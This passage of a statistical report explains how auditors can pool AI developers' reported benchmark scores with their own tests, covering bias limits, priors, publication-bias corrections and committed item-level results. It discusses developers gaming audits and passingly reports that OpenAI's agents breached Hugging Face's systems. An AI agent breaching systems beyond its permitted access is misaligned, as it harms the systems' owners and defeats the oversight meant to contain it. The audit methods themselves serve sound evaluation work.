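For b = 3, this is √(7.8 + 18) = 5.1 points. Pooling does worse than the auditor's own results only if the true bias is at least 41% larger than the assumed limit, whatever the sizes of the tests.

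| True bias (points) | Typical error, limit of 3 points | Coverage, limit of 3 points | Typical error, ordinary pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 97% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 95% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 92% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 74% | 6.6 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 20% | 12.9 |

Beyond that margin, the error keeps growing with the bias. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, propose an alternative for researchers who can't agree on a limit. Their rule is designed to keep the error as close as possible, in percentage terms, to that of someone who knew the best limit in advance. Their example uses two estimates of how much an extra newspaper raises voter turnout, one noisy and one more precise but possibly biased. A simple version of the rule has a mean squared error at most 46% above that benchmark, while testing for bias first can lead to an error 118% above it.

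The simple version works like anchored thresholding, which corrects all but a fixed margin of the observed gap, but it uses a much smaller margin. In the newspaper example the margin is 0.64 standard errors, compared with 2.45 for anchored thresholding in the worked case. At 0.64 standard errors, the auditor would move its estimate by at most about 1.1 points, however exaggerated the reported score. The estimate's typical error would be 2.0 points if the score were unbiased and at most 2.7 if it were biased.

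That trade-off is reasonable for an auditor who wants a single best estimate and doesn't know how large the bias is. But the method doesn't provide a confidence interval. To get a valid interval narrower than the one from its own tests alone, the auditor would still have to assume a limit on the bias.

### Learning the bias from past reports

The auditor could replace the limit with a probability distribution for the bias, based on earlier reports that someone has checked. If past biases averaged μ with a standard deviation of κ, the auditor subtracts μ from the new score and uses κ in place of b in the formula for the weight. The resulting estimate minimizes the average error over many such reports, not the worst-case error.

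Medical researchers do something similar when they supplement a trial's control group with patients from earlier trials. One method, the power prior introduced by Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen, raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 ignores the old data and 1 pools them fully. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* notes that the old data can be summary statistics, which is the form an auditor's outside data would take. For an average, a power of a₀ makes m outside tasks count as a₀·m tasks. A power of about 0.15 would reduce the 1,600 tasks to about 237, the same discount as a bias limit of 3 points.

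A fixed power doesn't discount the outside test enough for bias when that test is very large. With a power of 0.15, 160,000 tasks would count as about 24,000, and the auditor would treat the score as almost exact. With a 3-point limit on the bias, the report would still count as at most 278 tasks.

The commensurate prior avoids this problem. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes it as a distribution for the current study's value, centered on the old study's value, with a separate parameter for how far apart the two are likely to be. In an audit, that parameter corresponds to κ. If κ is 3 points, the auditor gives the reported score a weight of 0.30, the same as with a limit of 3 points.

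Both methods need a number for the discount. According to *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, choosing the power is often difficult, and later researchers have estimated it along with the other unknowns. But a single comparison gives little information about how much studies differ in general. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* found that one version of the power prior borrowed too much even from rather incomparable studies. It recommends these methods only where researchers can rule out large differences beforehand, or where the method works well across a wide range of differences. Ruling out large differences beforehand still requires the auditor to assume a limit on the bias.

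Past audits would supply more comparisons, but estimating κ precisely takes many of them. Suppose an auditor has five earlier audits like the worked case, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and subtracting the variances leaves an estimate of 3 points for κ. With only five gaps, the 95% interval for κ runs from 0 to about 11 points, so the new report could be worth anywhere from about 19 tasks to its full 1,600. Twenty audits with the same spread would narrow the interval to 1.4 to 5.3 points.

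The choice of past reports matters even more. If the auditor took μ and κ from SPAR's matched pairs (μ = 5 points, κ ≈ 11 points), the new report would be worth about 20 tasks, and the auditor's typical error would hardly change. If the auditor instead used Epoch AI's seven GPQA Diamond gaps (μ = 1.1 points, κ = 1.0 point) and allowed for uncertainty in their average, the same report would be worth about 920 tasks.

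Neither group is clearly the right guide to a developer's next report, because developers keep changing their benchmarks and protocols. Any record built on four-option science questions would have been a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which relied on an adapter. If an auditor relied on the GPQA Diamond gaps and the new score had a bias of 10 points, the auditor's typical error would be 5.3 points, more than twice the error without pooling.

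Unlike historical patients, a developer can also exploit the weighting. If it knows that accurate past reports give its scores more weight, it can report carefully on minor benchmarks and exaggerate on an important one.

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on Bayesian trials, published in January 2026, sets terms for this kind of borrowing and covers power priors and commensurate priors. According to Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, the agency asks companies to justify the relevance of outside evidence and to document its influence, for example by stating how many patients' data it is equivalent to. Mukherjee objects that this number shows only how strongly the analysis relies on the evidence and does not measure the damage if the evidence is wrong, and recommends simulating cases in which the old and new data conflict. An auditor should run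 similar simulations before using a developer's track record.

### Modeling which scores get published

If the bias comes from publishing only good results, the auditor could try to model the selection and reverse its effect. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) develops such a method for scientific journals. In its main model, each study produces a result with ordinary sampling error, and the chance of publication depends on that result.

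Replications can be used to estimate how the chance that a developer publishes a score depends on the score. If an AI developer published every score, a reported 82% followed by 78% on an independent rerun would be as common as a reported 78% followed by 82%. If the developer hides low scores, the first kind of pair is more common. The ratio of the first kind to the second equals the chance of publishing an 82% divided by the chance of publishing a 78%.

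Once the selection rule is known, they correct each published result by finding the true value for which that result would be the median of what gets published. Suppose a developer reruns a test until a score exceeds some bar and publishes that score. With a run-to-run standard error of 2 points, the corrections would be:

| Published score | Corrected score, bar at 80% | Corrected score, bar at 79% |
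|---|---|---|
| 80.5% | 75.4% | 79.4% |
| 81% | 78.9% | 80.4% |
| 84% | 83.9% | 84.0% |

The correction is large for a score just above the bar and shrinks to almost nothing for a score well above it. For a score just above the bar, the size of the correction depends heavily on where the bar is, so an auditor who misplaced the bar by one point could get the correction wrong by 4 points.

Andrews and Kasy applied their method to 18 economics experiments that another team had replicated. They estimated that statistically significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. After correction, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, up from 2. They also studied 73 psychology experiments. Even with this many experiments, they used simple models with only a few unknowns.

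One developer's scores would support much less. If the developer reports the best of several runs, the correction depends on how many runs it did. In the earlier GPQA Diamond example, the auditor should subtract about 2.3 points for the best of five runs and 4.4 for the best of 50. The auditor can't tell from the score alone whether a published 84% came from a model that truly scores 84% and was run once, or from one that truly scores 79.6% and was run 50 times.

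Rerunning several benchmarks would help a little. Suppose the developer reports the best of five runs on each of ten benchmarks like GPQA Diamond, and the auditor reruns each once. The average gap between the reported scores and the auditor's would typically be compatible with anything from one or two runs to about 20, so the correction could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.8 points. This also assumes the developer did the same number of runs on every benchmark.

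Andrews and Kasy have a second method that needs no replications. It compares precise studies with noisy ones, because selection distorts noisy results more. It assumes that a study's true effect is unrelated to its precision, which is doubtful for benchmarks. Some of the smallest benchmarks, such as FrontierMath Tier 4, are small because very hard problems are expensive to write, so low scores and large standard errors tend to go together.

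The correction also works only while the selection rule stays the same. Andrews and Kasy warn journals against changing their standards in response to the correction, because new standards would require new corrections. A developer that learned how many points an auditor subtracts could do more runs to offset the subtraction.

### Restricting the form of the bias

An auditor that knows something about the form of the bias can sometimes pool without knowing its size. *Efficient estimation and data fusion under general semiparametric restrictions* (2024) applies this idea to combining a randomized trial with biased observational records. It shows that many earlier assumptions about such a bias amount to restrictions on how the average outcome varies with the other measurements, and constructs efficient estimators that use those restrictions. In one of its examples, a record's outcome affects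 whether the record enters the data, much as a developer might drop failed runs. In that case, the new estimator was more precise than an existing method, both in theory and in simulations.

The paper's method uses individual records, but a simpler version works with averages. Suppose the 400 tasks in the worked case fall into two equal groups, such as flaws in web software and flaws in operating systems, and the developer publishes a score for each. If the bias is the same in both groups, it cancels out when one group's score is subtracted from the other's. The auditor's own estimate of that difference has a standard error of 5.0 points, and pooling it with the developer's reduces the standard error to 3.5 points, whatever the size of the bias.

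Assuming a constant bias does not help the auditor estimate the overall pass rate, because a constant bias of unknown size could explain any gap between the overall scores. The assumption may also be false, since a generous computing budget probably helps more on long tasks than on short ones, and training on public questions raises scores only on those questions. The auditor can test the assumption by comparing the discrepancies in the two groups, but the biases would have to differ by about 15.7 points for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

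### Who could check the assumptions?

| Approach | What the auditor must believe | What could contradict it | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the bias | All causes of bias together add up to no more than b | A large discrepancy | Someone with the developer's run logs and settings |
| Distribution from past reports | The new report resembles the earlier ones | A gap far outside the past range | No one, until someone audits the new report |
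| Selection model | The developer followed a particular rule for choosing scores | Reruns that don't fit the rule | Someone with a complete list of the developer's runs |
| Constant bias | The bias is the same for every group of tasks | Discrepancies that differ between groups | The auditor, with many more tasks |

For a single audit, a limit is the most useful of these assumptions, mainly because readers can see it and disagree with it. A reader who rejects a limit of 2 points can look up the result for 5. A distribution or a selection model requires the same judgment, but readers are less likely to notice it in the choice of past reports or of a publishing rule. A learned distribution would be more credible after a long series of audits of the same developer on similar tests.

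An auditor has little reason to pool if it can't justify a limit on the bias below about 5 points. At that limit, pooling guarantees a 12% reduction in mean squared error, which the auditor could also get by running 56 more tasks under its own protocol.

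## What would a developer have to disclose for pooling to be safe?

A developer would have to disclose its result on every item and commit to those results before the auditor chose which items to check. The auditor could then measure the developer's average error on a random subset and subtract it from the developer's score, without assuming any limit on how biased the developer's results are. In an example with 2,000 items, of which the auditor checks 400, the standard error is 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 from the auditor's 400 items alone. Current audit laws don't require developers to hand over such results, although the European Commission could probably request them.

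### Ranking the disclosures

Smaller disclosures also help. The table runs from the least useful to the most useful.

| Disclosure | What the auditor can do with it | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items and standard error | Give the reported score the right weight | All bias |
| Full protocol and model version | Run the same test, so that β means the same thing on both sides | Selective reporting, grading mistakes |
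| Every run and every model variant tested | Average all the runs, or calculate the effect of picking the best | Runs the developer leaves out |
| Result on every item, fixed in advance | Measure the developer's errors on a random subset and subtract them | Memorized items, or a different model served to the auditor |

A missing standard error matters little, because the auditor can safely use a cautious guess instead. A missing protocol can matter far more, as with the 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3. Without a full list of runs, a score on a test like GPQA Diamond can be off by a few points.

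The auditor has to take many of these disclosures on trust. A developer that discloses five runs may have done 20, and the auditor couldn't tell from the five. Item-level results are more useful because the auditor can check a sample of them. They also make the other disclosures unnecessary for estimating an average, since the correction works however the developer produced its results.

### Correcting the developer's average

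Suppose the developer releases a pass or fail for each of 2,000 items, and 56% are passes. The correct figure by the auditor's standard is 50%. The developer recorded a pass where the auditor would record a fail on 8% of the items, and the reverse on 2%, so the developer's pass rate is 6 points too high. The auditor does not yet know the correct figure or how often the two would disagree.

The auditor picks 400 items at random and scores them itself. It fails 33 items that the developer passed and passes 7 that the developer failed. The average difference is (7 − 33)/400, or −6.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 56 − 6.5 = 49.5%.

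To see why this works, let Dᵢ be the developer's result on item i and Yᵢ the auditor's. The auditor wants the average it would get by scoring all N items itself, which is

Ȳ_N = D̄_N + (1/N) Σ (Yᵢ − Dᵢ)

The auditor can calculate D̄_N, the developer's average, exactly. The second term is the average difference between the two sets of results, which the auditor knows only for the n items it checked. But the average over a random subset is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole set, so

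corrected estimate = D̄_N + (Ȳₙ − D̄ₙ)

is an unbiased estimate of Ȳ_N. Nothing here requires the developer's results to be accurate, or even honest. If the developer recorded a pass on every item, its average would be 100%, and the corrected estimate would equal the auditor's own pass rate on the subset.

The standard error depends on how much the differences vary. They are −1 on 8% of items, +1 on 2% and zero on the rest, so their variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The standard error is then

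√{(1 − 400/2,000) × 0.0964/400} = 0.0139

or 1.4 points. The factor in brackets allows for the fact that the auditor has already checked a fifth of the items. (If it checked all of them, no sampling error would remain.) Without the developer's results, the variance per item is 0.25 instead of 0.0964, and the standard error is 2.2 points. The auditor would have to score about 787 items to reach 1.4 points alone.

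These figures are for the 2,000 items only. If the items are a random draw from a larger set and the auditor wants to estimate performance on that set, the standard error rises to 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 from the 400 items alone. This is similar to the 1.7 points from efficient pooling in the worked case, but with item-level results the auditor runs each task once instead of twice and doesn't have to assume that the reporting bias is zero.

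### Why an average can't do this

The correction uses D̄ₙ, the developer's average on the auditor's subset, and a published average over all 2,000 items doesn't reveal it.

Suppose a model scores 52% on the auditor's 400 items and the developer reports 56% overall. The auditor may have drawn hard items, or the developer may have been too generous. If the developer's results on those 400 items average 52%, the items were hard, and the estimate should be 56%. If they average 56%, the developer was generous, and the estimate should stay at 52%. The auditor can't tell these cases apart from the overall average alone.

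The auditor could try to fill the gap by running the developer's protocol on the subset, such as the 100 of 500 SWE-bench Verified problems in the earlier example. That gives the results the developer should have got, which may differ from those it recorded. If the recorded results are 6 points higher and the auditor gives the discrepancy a weight of 0.8, its estimate will be 4.8 points too high. The developer's own records on the subset contain the same bias as its overall average, apart from sampling error, so the bias cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other.

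### When the developer's results are poor

Inaccurate results from the developer can't bias the corrected estimate, but they can make it less precise. The table uses the same 2,000 items, subset of 400 and true pass rate of 50%.

| Developer's results | Developer's average | Standard error, full correction (points) | Standard error, best weight (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the auditor's | 50% | 0 | 0 |
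| Wrongly pass 8%, wrongly fail 2% | 56% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Wrongly pass 20%, wrongly fail 5% | 65% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Pass everything | 100% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Coin flips | 50% | 3.2 | 2.2 |

In the last row, the full correction is worse than the auditor's own 2.2 points. This is the efficiency paradox again, and the remedy is again a smaller weight:

weighted estimate = Ȳₙ + λ(D̄_N − D̄ₙ)

A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the developer's data. The best weight is the slope from a regression of Y on D, which is 0.81 in the second row. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the same formula to AI evaluation, notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight and that, with a suitable weight, its variance is no larger than that of an estimate from the trusted data alone. Estimating the weight from the auditor's own 400 items adds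 a small bias, which is negligible at that sample size.

A developer therefore can't raise the expected estimate by exaggerating, which it could do under test-then-pool. It could still make the audit less conclusive by releasing careless results, but an auditor using the best weight would be no worse off than if the developer had released nothing.

### Survey sampling and prediction-powered inference

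The method comes from survey sampling, where statisticians call it the difference estimator. Financial auditors use it when they check a sample of a company's recorded account balances and estimate the total error from the errors they find.

It became popular in machine learning after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). The paper considers a scientist who has a few measurements that are hard to obtain and many easily generated model predictions, such as predicted protein structures. The method averages the predictions and subtracts a "rectifier", the average prediction error on the cases where the scientist has real measurements. The resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about how the predictions were made. In an audit, the developer's results serve as the predictions and the auditor's as the measurements.

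Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator for an average is the difference estimator. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) traces it to 1976 work by Cassel and colleagues, and shows that the later version with an adjustable weight is also a standard survey tool, the generalized regression estimator. The newer work extends the idea to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. For example, an auditor with item-level costs could use it to correct a developer's median cost per task.

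Mozer also warns against using one correction for two groups whose errors differ. Suppose an auditor compares two developers' models, and the first developer's results are 6 points too high while the second's are accurate. If the auditor checks equal numbers of items from each and subtracts the average error of 3 points from both scores, the difference between the scores doesn't change. It is still wrong by 6 points, however many items the auditor checks. The auditor needs a separate correction for each model.

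Several recent papers, including *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), apply prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), this literature combines inexpensive grades from AI judges with human feedback. Most of it assumes that the choice of tasks doesn't depend on earlier results. The 2026 paper relaxes this assumption for model rankings, where an evaluator may choose the next pair to compare based on the votes so far.

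An AI judge usually has no stake in the result, but a developer does. The same formula therefore needs stricter conditions in an audit.

### What the correction requires

The developer must commit to its results before the auditor draws the subset. Otherwise it could record honest results on the 400 items and exaggerate by 6 points on the other 1,600. Its average would be 4.8 points too high, and the auditor would find no errors to subtract. The developer can commit without publishing the results by publishing a cryptographic hash of the results file, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file, and then giving the file to the auditor. The auditor needs the whole file, because a developer that revealed only the 400 results could state an overall average that doesn't match its records.

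The auditor must also choose the items at random. If it checks only the 400 that are cheapest to run, it learns the developer's error rate on those items, which may be lower than the rate on long tasks, where the tools and computing budget matter more.

The auditor and the developer must test the same model. Otherwise the corrected estimate describes the model the auditor received, which may differ from the one customers use. This condition is the hardest to check from outside. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer that sometimes answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They trained detectors on 1,500 small classifiers and found that access to the model's internals was decisive and that the early layers helped the most. Large language models may behave differently, but the result suggests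 that an auditor who sees only outputs would struggle to detect such a substitution.

Finally, the auditor's own scoring must be reliable, because the correction replaces the developer's standard with the auditor's. If the auditor's grader rejects 4% of correct answers and the true pass rate is 50%, the corrected estimate will be 2 percentage points too low. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the best-practice guidance from the international network of government institutes, advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. The auditor should also score the items without seeing the developer's results, because they might influence how it scores borderline answers.

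The auditor can either regrade the developer's stored answers or run the model again. Regrading takes little work and can reveal lax grading, but it can't show that the developer kept the best of several runs. Rerunning can, because the auditor can then measure how far the recorded results on the subset exceed those of an ordinary run. But honest runs also disagree by chance. With a pass rate near one half and equal item and run variances, two of them would disagree on 25% of items. The full correction would then be no more precise than the auditor's own estimate, which has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the best weight would lower the standard error only to 1.9 points. The 10% disagreement in the main example is therefore more realistic for regrading, or for a model that nearly always passes or nearly always fails each item.

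An auditor who finds no disagreements should also be careful, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero. If 13 of the 2,000 results were wrong, a check of 400 items would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The auditor can conclude only that the developer's average is probably within about 0.7 points of what it would be under the auditor's standard.

### Leaks and trade secrets

Releasing a test's questions along with item-level results could ruin the test, because later models might train on the questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, recommends keeping part of every benchmark private. It adds that withholding only a small part wouldn't reduce the risk much, since developers can use the released questions to generate similar training data.

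The correction doesn't require anyone to publish questions, however. A list of item numbers marked pass or fail contains no test content, and the results for 2,000 items take up 250 bytes. The auditor needs the text of only the 400 items it draws, and it can keep that text confidential.

Leaks in the other direction are harder to prevent. The developer must run all 2,000 items to produce its results, so it has seen the whole test and could train a model on it. The correction would miss the effect of memorization, so the auditor would need fresh questions. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has started a program that tests models on data they haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. But if the developer has never seen the items, it has no results for the auditor to correct, and the auditor has to pay for the whole test.

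Developers also worry about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, although both had publicly endorsed the evaluators' editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies consider secret can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

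That concern is reasonable for full transcripts of an agent's work, which may show the developer's prompts, tools and methods. A list of passes and fails shows much less, though on a test of dangerous skills it could reveal which attacks a model can carry out. ISED proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. Under that approach, a developer could publish the average and the hash and give the list of results only to the auditor.

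A developer might also accept this trade more readily than a request for access to the model. In another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, which is statistically close to estimating a pass rate. Extra queries and computing power improved that estimate more than deeper access to the model did.

### What current rules give auditors

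Auditors have usually had to accept what developers offered. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the other assessments. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, so they could not have rerun a random subset of the developer's tests on it.

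Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits from January 1, 2028. Auditors must check whether a developer has complied with the Act, for example by publishing and following a safety framework, but they don't have to determine whether its test scores are correct.

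The Act gives auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" for that task. An auditor could argue that this includes item-level results, since developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, but neither the audit provisions nor the transparency provisions mention item-level results. The summaries have to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", but they could meet that requirement and still report only averages. Developers may also require auditors to review materials on site and forbid them to copy anything. That would be inconvenient, but an auditor could still draw the random subset and regrade stored answers there. The audit provisions don't mention running the model.

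In the European Union, the Commission has the strongest powers. Its AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and the European Commission's *Article 92* page says it can appoint independent experts and request access through programming interfaces or to source code. These powers apply from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page. The Commission can also request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance under Article 91, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), which seems broad enough to cover item-level results. But a private auditor can't use either power unless the Commission appoints it, and neither article requires developers to release item-level results unasked.

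The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, comes closest to an item-level rule. Developers that sign it must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples show what a test looks like but are too few to correct a score. If 10% of the developer's results were wrong, five samples would contain no errors 59% of the time, and a correction based on them would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

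The Code also obliges developers to provide "a sufficiently large number" of samples if the AI Office asks. With several hundred samples, the AI Office could apply the correction if it chose the item numbers itself and had the developer's result for every item. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says that signatories will give outside evaluators test sets and past evaluation results, though those results could be averages instead of results for each item. It also says that signatories won't store or analyze evaluators' test inputs without permission.

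Reporting standards such as STREAM (ChemBio) mostly call for better summaries. ISED asks for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations, along with the protocol and model settings, but its minimum reporting list doesn't include item-level results. NIST intends its draft practices to be voluntary, so they can't compel a developer to release anything.

The technical obstacles are small. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes EveryEvalEver, a shared format for evaluation results that can store a model's answer to each prompt and comes with automatic converters from three common testing tools. Contributors can leave fields blank, so a developer can use the format and still publish only an average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should treat item-level releases as basic infrastructure, and presents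 an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 items from widely used benchmarks to show that this is feasible. An auditor could use such an archive to correct a developer's average only if it contained the developer's own results and the developer had committed to them before the auditor drew its subset.
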